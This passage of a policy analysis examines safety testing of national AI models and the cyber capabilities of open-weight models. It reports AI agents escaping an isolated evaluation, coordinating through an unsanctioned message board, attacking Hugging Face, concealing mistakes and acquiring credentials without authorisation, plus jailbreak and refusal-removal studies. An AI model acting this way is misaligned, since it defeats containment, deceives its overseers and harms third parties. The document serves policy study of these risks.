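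The laboratory hopes to analyse tens of thousands of agents a year. Even 20,000 would mean about 80 every working day, so most of the work has to be automated. Automated testing suits a bank checking whether its chatbot leaks account numbers, but not a search for unfamiliar dangers in a new base model, which can take specialists weeks. Emirati developers can submit their models for testing before release, but the press release does not mention any requirement to do so.

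*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) in Dubai, called for a dedicated AI safety institute. It noted that the UAE's chip agreements with the United States included binding security commitments. Those commitments are meant to prevent the diversion of technology, so the UAE can meet them in full without testing any model for dangerous capabilities.

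Saudi Arabia has done more to write AI rules than to build testing capacity. In July 2026, its data and AI authority, SDAIA, adopted a national risk-management framework that applies to public and private developers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That database classifies the framework as a testing requirement, but law firm Gowling WLG's guide, *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, describes it as a governance tool that sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. SDAIA has also consulted on a separate draft policy that does include a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026).

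Saudi officials almost certainly know about severe AI risks. SDAIA helped prepare the International AI Safety Report for the second year running, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. But finding people to test models for these risks is much harder than reading or even writing about the tests.

Kazakhstan and Brazil are also outside the network, but this matters less there for now because Kazakhstan's national models appear to build on foreign ones and Brazil has not yet shown that it can train a large model from scratch with state support. Either country could still make a foreign model less safe by adapting it.

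### Which developers made promises

The most demanding international promises are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The companies agreed to define levels of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. They also agreed to publish, by February 2025, a framework explaining how they would do this. The commitments are voluntary, with no fines for companies that ignore them.

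Several signatories have close links to national programmes, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the maker of Falcon, in Abu Dhabi, and Naver and Samsung in South Korea. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, including Naver and G42 but not the Technology Innovation Institute. G42's framework covers biological threats and offensive cyber operations. Naver's provides for evaluating its most capable systems every three months.

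South Korea's contest then eliminated Naver's team. The three teams still competing, from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, never signed the Seoul commitments. Naver's safety framework evidently did not secure it a place, though there is no sign that the ministry penalised it for having one. A contest worth thousands of chips is a very good opportunity for a government to reward developers that invest in safety.

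The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence also did not sign, although it launched the first K2 Think with G42. The university's announcement of the second version does not mention G42's risk thresholds.

### What developers publish about testing

MBZUAI published more about the safety of K2 Think V2 than many national programmes do about their models. The university tested how the model handled harmful requests and added red-teaming on regional and cultural subjects.

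| Area | Examples | Safety rate | MBZUAI's risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and public safety | Violence, hate, crime, medical advice | 98.2% | Low |
| Truthfulness and reliability | Misinformation, deception | 98.0% | Low |
| Societal alignment | Discrimination, bias, toxicity | 97.3% | Low |
| Data and infrastructure | Privacy, personal data, physical safety | 83.0% | Critical |

MBZUAI calls this the final evaluation before release, and it released the model with one of four areas rated "Critical". It acknowledged room for improvement on physical safety and leaks of personal data. The announcement gives no result that would have stopped the release, though a developer with release conditions would state one in advance. Perhaps the university had such a condition and the model met it. If so, publishing it would have had no downside and would have made the rating much easier to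 interpret.

The model also refused 89.5 per cent of requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The university calls this an improvement of over 66 per cent on earlier releases. The previous version therefore refused at most 54 per cent if the improvement is relative, or at most 23 per cent if it is in percentage points. Either way, the university had released a model that answered many of these requests, then measured the problem and largely fixed it, which is what good safety practice should produce.

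Even with a refusal rate of 89.5 per cent, someone who made ten different requests would have about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer, if refusals were independent. Requests from one person tend to be similar, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

More importantly, a refusal rate does not measure what a model can do. To find out whether a model can write a working exploit, a tester can train away its refusals and test what it writes. A model that refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests may be more dangerous than one that refuses half, if only the first has the expert knowledge to give useful answers. Refusals provide real protection in a closed model, but anyone with modest skills can train them out of an open-weight model like K2 Think V2, whose developer also published its training code. Ability therefore matters more than refusals when assessing open-weight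 models.

The announcement reports no such measurement for cyber security and no tests for biological weapons or loss of control. The lack of loss-of-control tests is fairly reasonable, because the university had not yet trained the model to use tools as an agent. It plans to do that next, though, and a model that can act on other computers needs additional tests.

Outside testing, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covered a different subject, the model's capabilities and reliability. It found a hallucination rate of 52 per cent on a test of factual knowledge, down from 89 per cent for K2-V2. The university's own tests gave the model 98 per cent for "truthfulness and reliability". The scores do not contradict each other, since the university's category covers misinformation and deception rather than how often the model guesses wrongly. But a reader who saw only the developer's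 table might conclude that the model rarely made things up.

Other programmes have published less, or on different subjects. Sarvam AI's paragraph on safety mentions no outside evaluation. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM comes from Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The Union of Arab Chambers' *Saudi Arabia to Launch First Arabic AI Model* (2025) reports that 40 researchers built it and that it has "cultural and political safety safeguards tailored to the region".

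A state-backed programme's definition of "safety" can include political safeguards, which may stop a chatbot from insulting a religion or criticising a ministry. These safeguards do not stop it from helping someone make a nerve agent, so a programme can spend a good deal of money on what it calls safety without making progress on severe risks.

The evidence on older national models is similarly mixed. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no safety measures in the developers' documentation for Typhoon, from the Thai financial group SCBX, or for the models of AI Sweden, Sweden's national AI centre. Technical reports for Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's Exaone did describe safety work, but it was unclear whether the measures carried over to later versions.

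| Model | Safety work described | Test of dangerous abilities described | Outside safety test described |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think V2 (UAE) | Refusal tests and red-teaming | No; refusals of exploit requests only | No; capabilities and reliability only |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | Safety training and red-teaming | No | No |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | Cultural and political safeguards | No | No |
| AI Sweden's models | None found by Chae and colleagues | No | No |

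The table is based on the developers' announcements and, for Sweden, the academic review, so someone may have run a test even where the table says "no". A developer may have good reasons to say little, because a detailed report on biological tests could help people who want to cause harm, and a defence ministry may want its results kept secret. These reasons justify withholding the questions and the model's answers, but not whether a test took place or whether the model passed.

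With open-weight models, outsiders need not wait for the developer to publish, and a few have run their own tests.

### How national models respond to adversarial prompts

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, compared ten models in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. Most of the study concerned culture, and the researchers tested safety separately. They wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm or dangerous advice, and sensitive historical topics. They put each request to the models in 75 adversarial versions, which gave 750 answers per model.

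Attacks on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded 117 times out of 750, or 15.6 per cent. On small models from companies with mainly domestic markets, the rate ranged from 32.2 to 73.6 per cent. The Thai and Swedish models, both built from that same Llama model, were two to three times as vulnerable as the original.

Comparing Llama with another developer's version of it gives better evidence than the overall range, because any gap must come from what that developer did to the model. Meta has far more money and staff than a Thai bank's AI team, so a gap between models they built separately could have many causes.

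The likely mechanism resembles the catastrophic forgetting that Singapore's engineers encountered. A model learns to refuse during a relatively short stage near the end of training. When another developer then trains it on a large amount of ordinary text, its parameters shift and it can lose some of its refusals. The Singaporean team noticed its problem because it measured instruction-following, but a team that measured only the model's Thai or Norwegian would not detect the loss of refusals.

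The two models did not gain much in exchange. On multiple-choice questions about Thai society and general knowledge, Typhoon scored 45.8 per cent and the original Llama 47.1. On Norwegian questions, AI Sweden's model scored 61.4 and Llama 62.4. Native speakers rated the fluency of Typhoon's Thai answers at 3 out of 5 and Llama's at 1, but they thought AI Sweden's Norwegian was worse than the original's. Only 15 people took part across all six languages, so these ratings are rough.

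The safety results have larger weaknesses. Chae and colleagues used only one attack method and acknowledge that others might rank the models differently. The 750 answers also come from only ten requests, so each request accounts for a tenth of the result. A model that was lax about hate speech but strict about everything else could look much worse than its developer would expect. Two of the ten requests also concerned sensitive history, on which countries may reasonably want different answers.

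The models are small and, by late 2026, old. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and K2 Think V2's improvement suggests that developers have since become better at preserving refusals. The study also defines sovereign models broadly enough to include products of Mistral and Alibaba, so its sample is not limited to programmes backed by public funding or computing.

The study's main limitation is that it did not test for severe risks. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that answers three-quarters of harmful requests is probably less dangerous than a frontier model that answers one in a thousand. The study does show that fine-tuning a model for a national language can undo the original developer's safety work, and that some developers released the resulting models anyway.

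### Why severe risks get little attention

A lack of money or skill could explain some of these gaps, but many governments also consider other risks more urgent. The Carnegie Endowment and Stanford University held a workshop on AI sovereignty on 17 June 2026, five days after the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5. Stanford's resulting memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, concludes that debates on the subject have rarely focused on shared catastrophic threats. Middle powers and emerging economies worry more about depending on foreign suppliers, market concentration, and foreigners extracting value from their data and labour. Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and rogue AI agents seem more remote to them.

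The memo calls this a "risk perception gap". In poorer countries, the AI risks people recognise most easily are economic, such as the loss of informal jobs and lower pay for work that feeds into global supply chains. A finance minister choosing between a biosecurity test and a model that helps farmers in their own language will find the model much easier to defend.

Washington issued the Fable 5 directive over a safety concern, but foreign governments mostly noticed that Washington had a "kill switch". The directive gave them a reason to speed up training but little reason to spend more on testing.

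This account comes from two American institutions whose stated interests included how the United States should spread its technology. Their workshop included experts from civil society, industry and academia, but it was not a survey of foreign officials. The changing focus of the international AI summits nevertheless supports the account. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces their shift from the existential risks of frontier systems at Bletchley Park in 2023 to AI's real-world impact in New Delhi in February 2026. According to ISAS's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the Delhi meeting widened the agenda to development and inclusion, and left companies' transparency and safety research to voluntary commitments.

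A country whose models are well behind the frontier may be right to worry about jobs and language before severe risks, because frontier developers create most of those risks and a government in Delhi or Brasília has limited influence over them. The memo predicts that attention to shared risks will grow if powerful models spread and cause serious cross-border harm, such as failures in critical infrastructure, but a government that starts recruiting evaluators only then will be years late.

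India may already be starting to change its mind about regulating AI. In September its IT ministry saw no reason to slow down, and officials told Business Standard that companies already had a duty to report AI incidents (*No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). In October, Shrivastava cited the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company as evidence of a "dire need" for regulation and guardrails. Shrivastava was also concerned about dependence, and wanted India to help write any international rules rather than leave them to Washington and Beijing.

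### Failures at the leading laboratories

The attack that worried Shrivastava is also the best argument against judging national programmes by their paperwork. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, where many national programmes publish their models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, according to Business Standard, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, in which its models had concealed mistakes, acquired credentials without authorisation and communicated between environments that should have been separate.

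OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, published a safety framework and employed some of the world's most experienced testers, but this did not keep its agents contained. Amazon's researchers also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. A fair comparison should therefore set what national programmes do against what the leading laboratories do, including their failures, rather than what those laboratories promise.

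On that basis the gap narrows somewhat. Neither Sarvam AI nor the university in Abu Dhabi is known to have caused an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But this reflects their models more than their safety practice. K2 Think V2 was not built to act as an agent, and nobody has reported either developer running a thousand agents at once.

The leading laboratories are also much better at detecting failures. The public knows about the attack and the six other cases because investigators examined them and OpenAI disclosed its findings. A programme without outside evaluators could have smaller failures of the same kind and never learn of them. For a latecomer, being able to detect incidents may be more useful than having a long policy document.

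The Hugging Face attack also shows a risk in telling every national programme to run the same tests as OpenAI, because the agents escaped during a test of their cyber abilities. To measure how dangerous a model is, testers have to let it try dangerous things, which is safe only if it can't get out of the test environment. A weak model is unlikely to break out, so a small programme can begin with fairly simple precautions. As it trains better agents, it will need the kind of containment that OpenAI, one of the world's richest AI companies, failed to maintain.

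## What domestic training adds to the risk from models anyone can download

Careless work in a national programme helps criminals only if the programme's model offers them something they could not already get from a downloadable one. As of late 2026, the best downloadable models come from China and are more capable than nearly every model that governments outside China have funded.

### How far behind state-backed models are

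South Korea's contest has probably produced the strongest state-backed models. In August, Motif's entry scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the other three scored 37, 35 and 31 (서, 2026, *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*). These scores do not convert neatly into a lead or lag in months. They are also hard to compare with later scores because Artificial Analysis revised its index in early September (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

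A newer Korean model is easier to compare with open-weight models. In November LG AI Research, one of the three remaining teams, offered free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, an upgrade of its August entry. LG compared it with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 to GLM-5.3's 71.6 on office automation and 78.0 to 79.0 on web research, according to *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026). On these tests LG was about three months behind Z.ai. That is a best case, because LG ran the tests itself. LG's combined score on 24 measures had also risen by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, which suggests that it trained the model for this kind of task.

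The Chinese models in turn trail the best closed American ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered general ability and found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

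Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). They counted the lag back from October. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August gives four to five months, which agrees with AISI's range.

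| Model | Released | Roughly matches | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | CAISI, general ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI, hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | August 2026 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, March and April 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | 4–5 months |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 (South Korea) | November 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | LG's own tests | 3 months behind an open-weight model |
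| Sarvam 105B (India) | March 2026 | Claude 4 Sonnet, May 2025, on science questions only | Sarvam AI's own tests | 10 months or more |

If GLM-5.3 is as far behind in office work as it is in hacking, K-EXAONE 2.5 was seven to eight months behind the frontier when it came out. Most other state-backed models are probably a year or more behind. These estimates are rough, because almost all the evidence on national models comes from general benchmarks, and a model can be good at office work but poor at hacking.

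### Why an older model can still do harm

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The operators got the model to help by telling it that it was testing defences, and it did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model sometimes produced false results, so people had to check its output. A national model fourteen months behind the frontier in November 2026 would be about as capable as the best models were at the time of that campaign.

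GLM-5.3 is a more recent example. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its security fixes before they reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from a published fix to the flaw and write an attack on browsers that did not yet have the update. It compromised six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. GLM-5.3 could do this even though it was then 11 points below the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

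The relative gap does matter to organisations that can use the better model first. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders to whom Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A long lag gives such defenders more time. It helps much less at a hospital that installs updates late or never changed a default password, and the AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited such weaknesses. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models behind the frontier.

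A national model can be dangerous even if it is far behind the frontier. Whether it adds to the existing risk depends on which models criminals could download anyway.

### What anyone could download in July 2026

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good baseline because two government bodies ran the same tests on an open-weight model and its closed rivals. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results between those dates.

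They used ExploitBench, a benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from crashing V8 up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

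They also gave the model access to The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American scores on ExploitBench come from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, average |
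|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on an average of 20. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times.

A criminal with a one-in-ten chance of success can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, seven would give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that an attempt of the same maximum length would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 is larger and may cost more to run, but probably not enough to deter an organised gang.

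A real network would be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers left deliberately. After a failed attack, a real company might also block the way in before a second attempt.

For a criminal, however, the American lead is smaller than the table shows. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

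### How quickly the baseline has risen

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month. The company held back the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Japan's AI safety institute later found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

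The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the company's suite of long attack scenarios.

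Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in this result. But the percentage matters little for an open-weight model, since users can remove its refusals altogether.

Moonshot tried a different precaution in October, cutting hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Even if this weakened the model, it still performed near the level that had alarmed Washington in June. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones, and that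 neither completed a fourth, harder one.

Five months after the US government barred all foreigners from using Mythos 5, anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests. Closed models had meanwhile improved too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest Astra models solved AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The lag between open and closed models has therefore stayed about the same, while both have become much more dangerous.

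Some defenders of open models have been reconsidering. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that AI's cyber risks began to materialise in October, with a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". Lambert also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

### A test for additional risk

For each harmful task d and language l, let c(d, l) measure how well a model can help with that task in that language. A newly published model adds misuse risk only if, for at least one combination of task and language,

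c_new(d, l) > max c_i(d, l)

where the maximum covers all the models that people can already download. Someone who wants to write malware will choose the best of those, so publishing a worse one makes no difference to what that person can do.

A domestically trained model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the models anyone can download, provided it is cheaper to run. Kimi K3 is so large that it needs a rack of expensive chips, so a much smaller model that was just as good at hacking would put that ability within reach of more people. It is therefore fairest to compare a new model with existing ones that cost about as much to run.

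A national model that is ahead of all the downloadable ones adds risk only until somebody else publishes one as good. The total extra harm is roughly the extra harm per month multiplied by the number of months until that happens. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking for about six weeks before Kimi K3's weights were due. Kimi K3 then led for about a month at most, and GLM-5.3 for about three months until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. On this record, a national model that took the lead would bring a dangerous ability forward by one to three months. An attacker can do a lot in three months, but this is a much smaller effect than creating an ability that would otherwise never have existed.

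By this test, most national programmes currently add almost nothing to the risk of cyberattacks. K-EXAONE 2.5 at best matched a three-month-old model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already overtaken. South Korea's frontier project will add very little misuse risk if it matches China's best open models, as planned, and some if it overtakes them.

A model can be mediocre overall and still be the best available at one dangerous task, which general benchmarks would not reveal. A state laboratory could train a model on unpublished results from pathogen research, for example, or on the control systems of its own power stations. Governments hold a good deal of data that no Chinese or American developer has seen, and using it is one of the attractions of a national model. The case for testing national models for specific dangers is therefore stronger than their overall scores would suggest, though there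 is no public evidence that training on such data has yet made any of them better at a dangerous task than the models anyone can download.

Language is the other possible exception. Computer code is much the same in every country, so a better Tamil or Khmer model does little for a hacker, but it could do more for someone running telephone scams or writing propaganda. Even so, a domestic model is not necessarily the best in its own language. Researchers at Seoul National University tested Korean and foreign models on 9,396 questions in Korean, and foreign models came first in all seven areas (서 2026, *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). Google's open-weight Gemma 4 was the best at following instructions, scoring 85 per cent against 77 per cent for the top Korean model. The study left out the four Korean models from the August round, which might have done better.

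Domestic training is more likely to add risk in smaller languages than in Korean, which is well represented on the internet. Singapore's work on Llama, for example, probably made the model more useful to fraudsters in the region as well as to teachers. Fraud in Lao or Khmer does real harm, but it is not the sort of severe harm that frontier safety institutions were set up to prevent.

The baseline could also stop rising if other Chinese developers followed Alibaba in becoming more closed, whether for profit or because their government told them to. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but a Korean team three months behind could overtake it within a year. The team's next release would then set the baseline for everyone, and Seoul's decisions about what to publish would matter far more than they do now.

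### When the number of developers matters

Most national programmes publish their models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that, as of January 2026, 43 of the 50 model projects in the CNAS index had published weights or promised to.

| Release status | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weights available under a permissive licence | 26 |
| Weights available with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use | 11 |
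| Announced as open but not yet released | 6 |
| Closed | 3 |
| Unclear | 4 |

The three closed models belong to Brazil, Oman and Vietnam, and at least two of them are for government work. A licence that bans commercial use will not stop a criminal, so models with restrictive licences are as open to misuse as those with permissive ones.

Suppose that n developers can each build a model that exceeds the baseline in some dangerous way, and that each has a probability p of publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

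1 − (1 − p)^n

Even if every developer is fairly careful, with an independent 5 per cent chance of making a dangerous release, the chance that at least one does so is 23 per cent with five developers and 54 per cent with fifteen.

How much one more developer adds to the risk depends on how many there are already. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a dangerous release, the chance of at least one would be 30 per cent before any national programme joined them. An eighth developer would raise it to 34 per cent. A few serious newcomers would therefore add modestly to the risk, but fifteen would more than double it, to 68 per cent.

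These calculations assume that all the developers are equally capable, which is false today. A team that has fine-tuned an old Llama model for Greek cannot mistakenly publish a hacking tool more capable than any before it, so its p is close to zero. The formula should count only the handful of developers that could exceed the baseline, not all 43 projects. Falling training costs will let more developers reach any fixed level of ability, but the baseline is rising too.

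The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful. They use the same base models, read the same papers and run the same few tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose their shared tests are good enough half the time, and nobody then publishes a dangerous model. The other half of the time the tests are bad, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of publishing one. The average for each developer is still 5 per cent, but the chance of at least one dangerous release changes.

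| Number of developers | Independent decisions | Shared tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 15 | 54% | 40% |

When developers tend to make the same mistakes, it is less likely that any of them publishes a dangerous model, but more likely that several do so at once. Imitation, however, can raise the chance that someone publishes one. If one company publishes a capable model and nothing terrible happens in the first month, its competitors may conclude that they are losing customers by being cautious.

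The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even among careful, well-meaning people, when each of them can take an action that affects everyone and decides separately whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them favours it, even if all the others think it a mistake.

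Suppose that publishing a certain model would do net harm of 1 on some scale, and that each developer estimates its value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly think the release beneficial 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five developers and 93 per cent with fifteen.

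Developers disagree about when a model's weights are safe to release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August against open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier, while Z.ai judged that two weeks of partner testing was enough for GLM-5.3. Either company could have been mistaken, but only Z.ai decided whether to release the weights. If Z.ai was wrong, later evidence will help defenders prepare but will not undo the release.

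The curse applies less strongly to models below the baseline, because publishing them does little harm whoever is right. It does not apply to a state-backed model that the government keeps to itself.

### Risks that do not depend on publication

The download test misses dangers that can arise before anyone publishes a model, or even if no one does. A few of these dangers are smaller than they first appear.

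Domestic training adds the risk of accidents during training and testing. An agent can break out of a test environment while its weights are still secret, as OpenAI's did in July. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute such incidents to human decisions about safeguards and isolation, and argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from poor containment rather than from the models' abilities. Every additional team that trains capable agents can make the same kinds of mistakes. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests, so a model can be hard to control even if it is not at the frontier.

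A government that trains no models can have a similar accident with a downloaded agent, but training involves far more runs, often with unfinished models whose behaviour nobody has yet studied. A lagging national programme adds risk most clearly through this route, because the risk depends on what the developer does rather than on how its model compares with Moonshot's.

**Theft of weights.** Theft adds to the risk only once a programme has built a dangerous model that is better than those anyone can download, and has decided to keep it closed. Keeping it closed then reduces the risk only if the programme can protect the weights. A university that has published all its previous models may have little experience of protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service. Anyone who stole them could use the model without the monitoring that a company can apply to its customers.

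**Military and police use.** Companies that run closed models set rules for their customers and can cut off a police force that breaks them. A government avoids this check by running its own model, whether it trains one or downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro. Domestic training also lets it build a model around secret files, local dialects or a particular weapons system, and gives it engineers who can keep improving the model. Domestic training therefore matters most for uses that need specialised data, such as searching intercepted calls in a minority language.

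**Less outside leverage.** A government that depends on a foreign supplier must take some account of that supplier's conditions. The June directive showed how crude this leverage can be by cutting off hospitals and banks along with everyone else. Open weights have already removed most of this leverage for models up to the baseline. A country that can train its own models would also escape future restrictions on better ones, including restrictions meant to make it test them. It would still need chips, so outsiders would keep some influence, though less over a government that had already bought its cluster.

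Domestic training gives a country a reserve of skilled staff. Specialists in nuclear proliferation use the term latency for a country's ability to build a weapon quickly if it decides to. Similarly, a team that can train a language model for schools could start work on a military one within weeks of a change of government. Benchmarks of its published models would not reveal this capacity. Engineers can also take their skills to other employers, at home or abroad. The same people could test foreign models and find flaws in their own country's networks. Whether the reserve increases risk therefore depends a good deal on who employs them.

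### The case that national models are harmless or helpful

Supporters of national programmes can accept all of this and still think the worry is misplaced. Almost all the programmes' models are small or out of date compared with those developed in Hangzhou or Beijing. If a Swiss or Indian model adds nothing to what a criminal can already download, even a modest public benefit justifies publishing it.

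The benefits of domestic training can be more than modest for people whose languages the large developers neglect. A farmer who speaks only Lao gets little from a model that works well only in English. Foreign developers may eventually serve such languages well, but they have less commercial reason to, and a national programme doesn't have to wait for them.

Open national models are also easier to inspect. AISI points out that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and its own staff do such work. Outside users also know that the developer will not change the model without warning. A programme that trains from scratch can also let local researchers examine the training data, which developers of most foreign models do not publish. However, several of these countries have few auditors who could use this access.

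The argument about power is harder to weigh. If only a few companies in two countries can build capable models, their owners and governments could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. More developers would make that less likely, but would also make it more likely that one of them publishes something dangerous. This trade-off exists at the frontier but hardly arises for models that are a year behind, which pose little risk and do little to reduce the leaders' advantage.

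For now, the supporters have the stronger argument about misuse, at least for hacking, where the evidence is best. Their case is weaker for accidents, which do not require a state-of-the-art model, and for biology, where public tests of national models are scarce. It would also weaken quickly if a programme trained on dangerous data that others lack, or if China's developers stopped publishing their best models and a Korean team kept publishing its own.

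## Ways to spread safety practice along with training capacity

If most national models add little to what criminals can already download, and the clearest new danger is an accident during training or testing, spreading good testing and containment practices will probably achieve more than trying to stop the programmes. Several groups could help, though each approach has an obvious weakness.

| Approach | Who acts | Lever | What the recipient state must do | Where it breaks |
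|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip conditions | US government | Export licences | Test models and allow checks in order to buy large clusters | Small clusters are enough for many capable models |
| Assured access | US government and AI companies | The best closed models | Make safety commitments in return for a guaranteed service | Few governments trust the guarantee |
| Shared testing | Existing safety institutes and neighbouring states | Staff, software and secure facilities | Submit models before release and act on the results | Testers cannot delay a release |
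| Funding conditions | The state itself, or a development bank | Grants and computing time | Withhold support until a model passes | The funder wants the launch to go ahead |
| International rules | Groups of states and companies | Reputation and common standards | Sign and comply | The largest suppliers can stay out |

### Conditions on chips

Nearly every national programme has to buy American chips, so export licences seem a natural place to ask for safety tests. The US government has designed several systems that could have included such tests.

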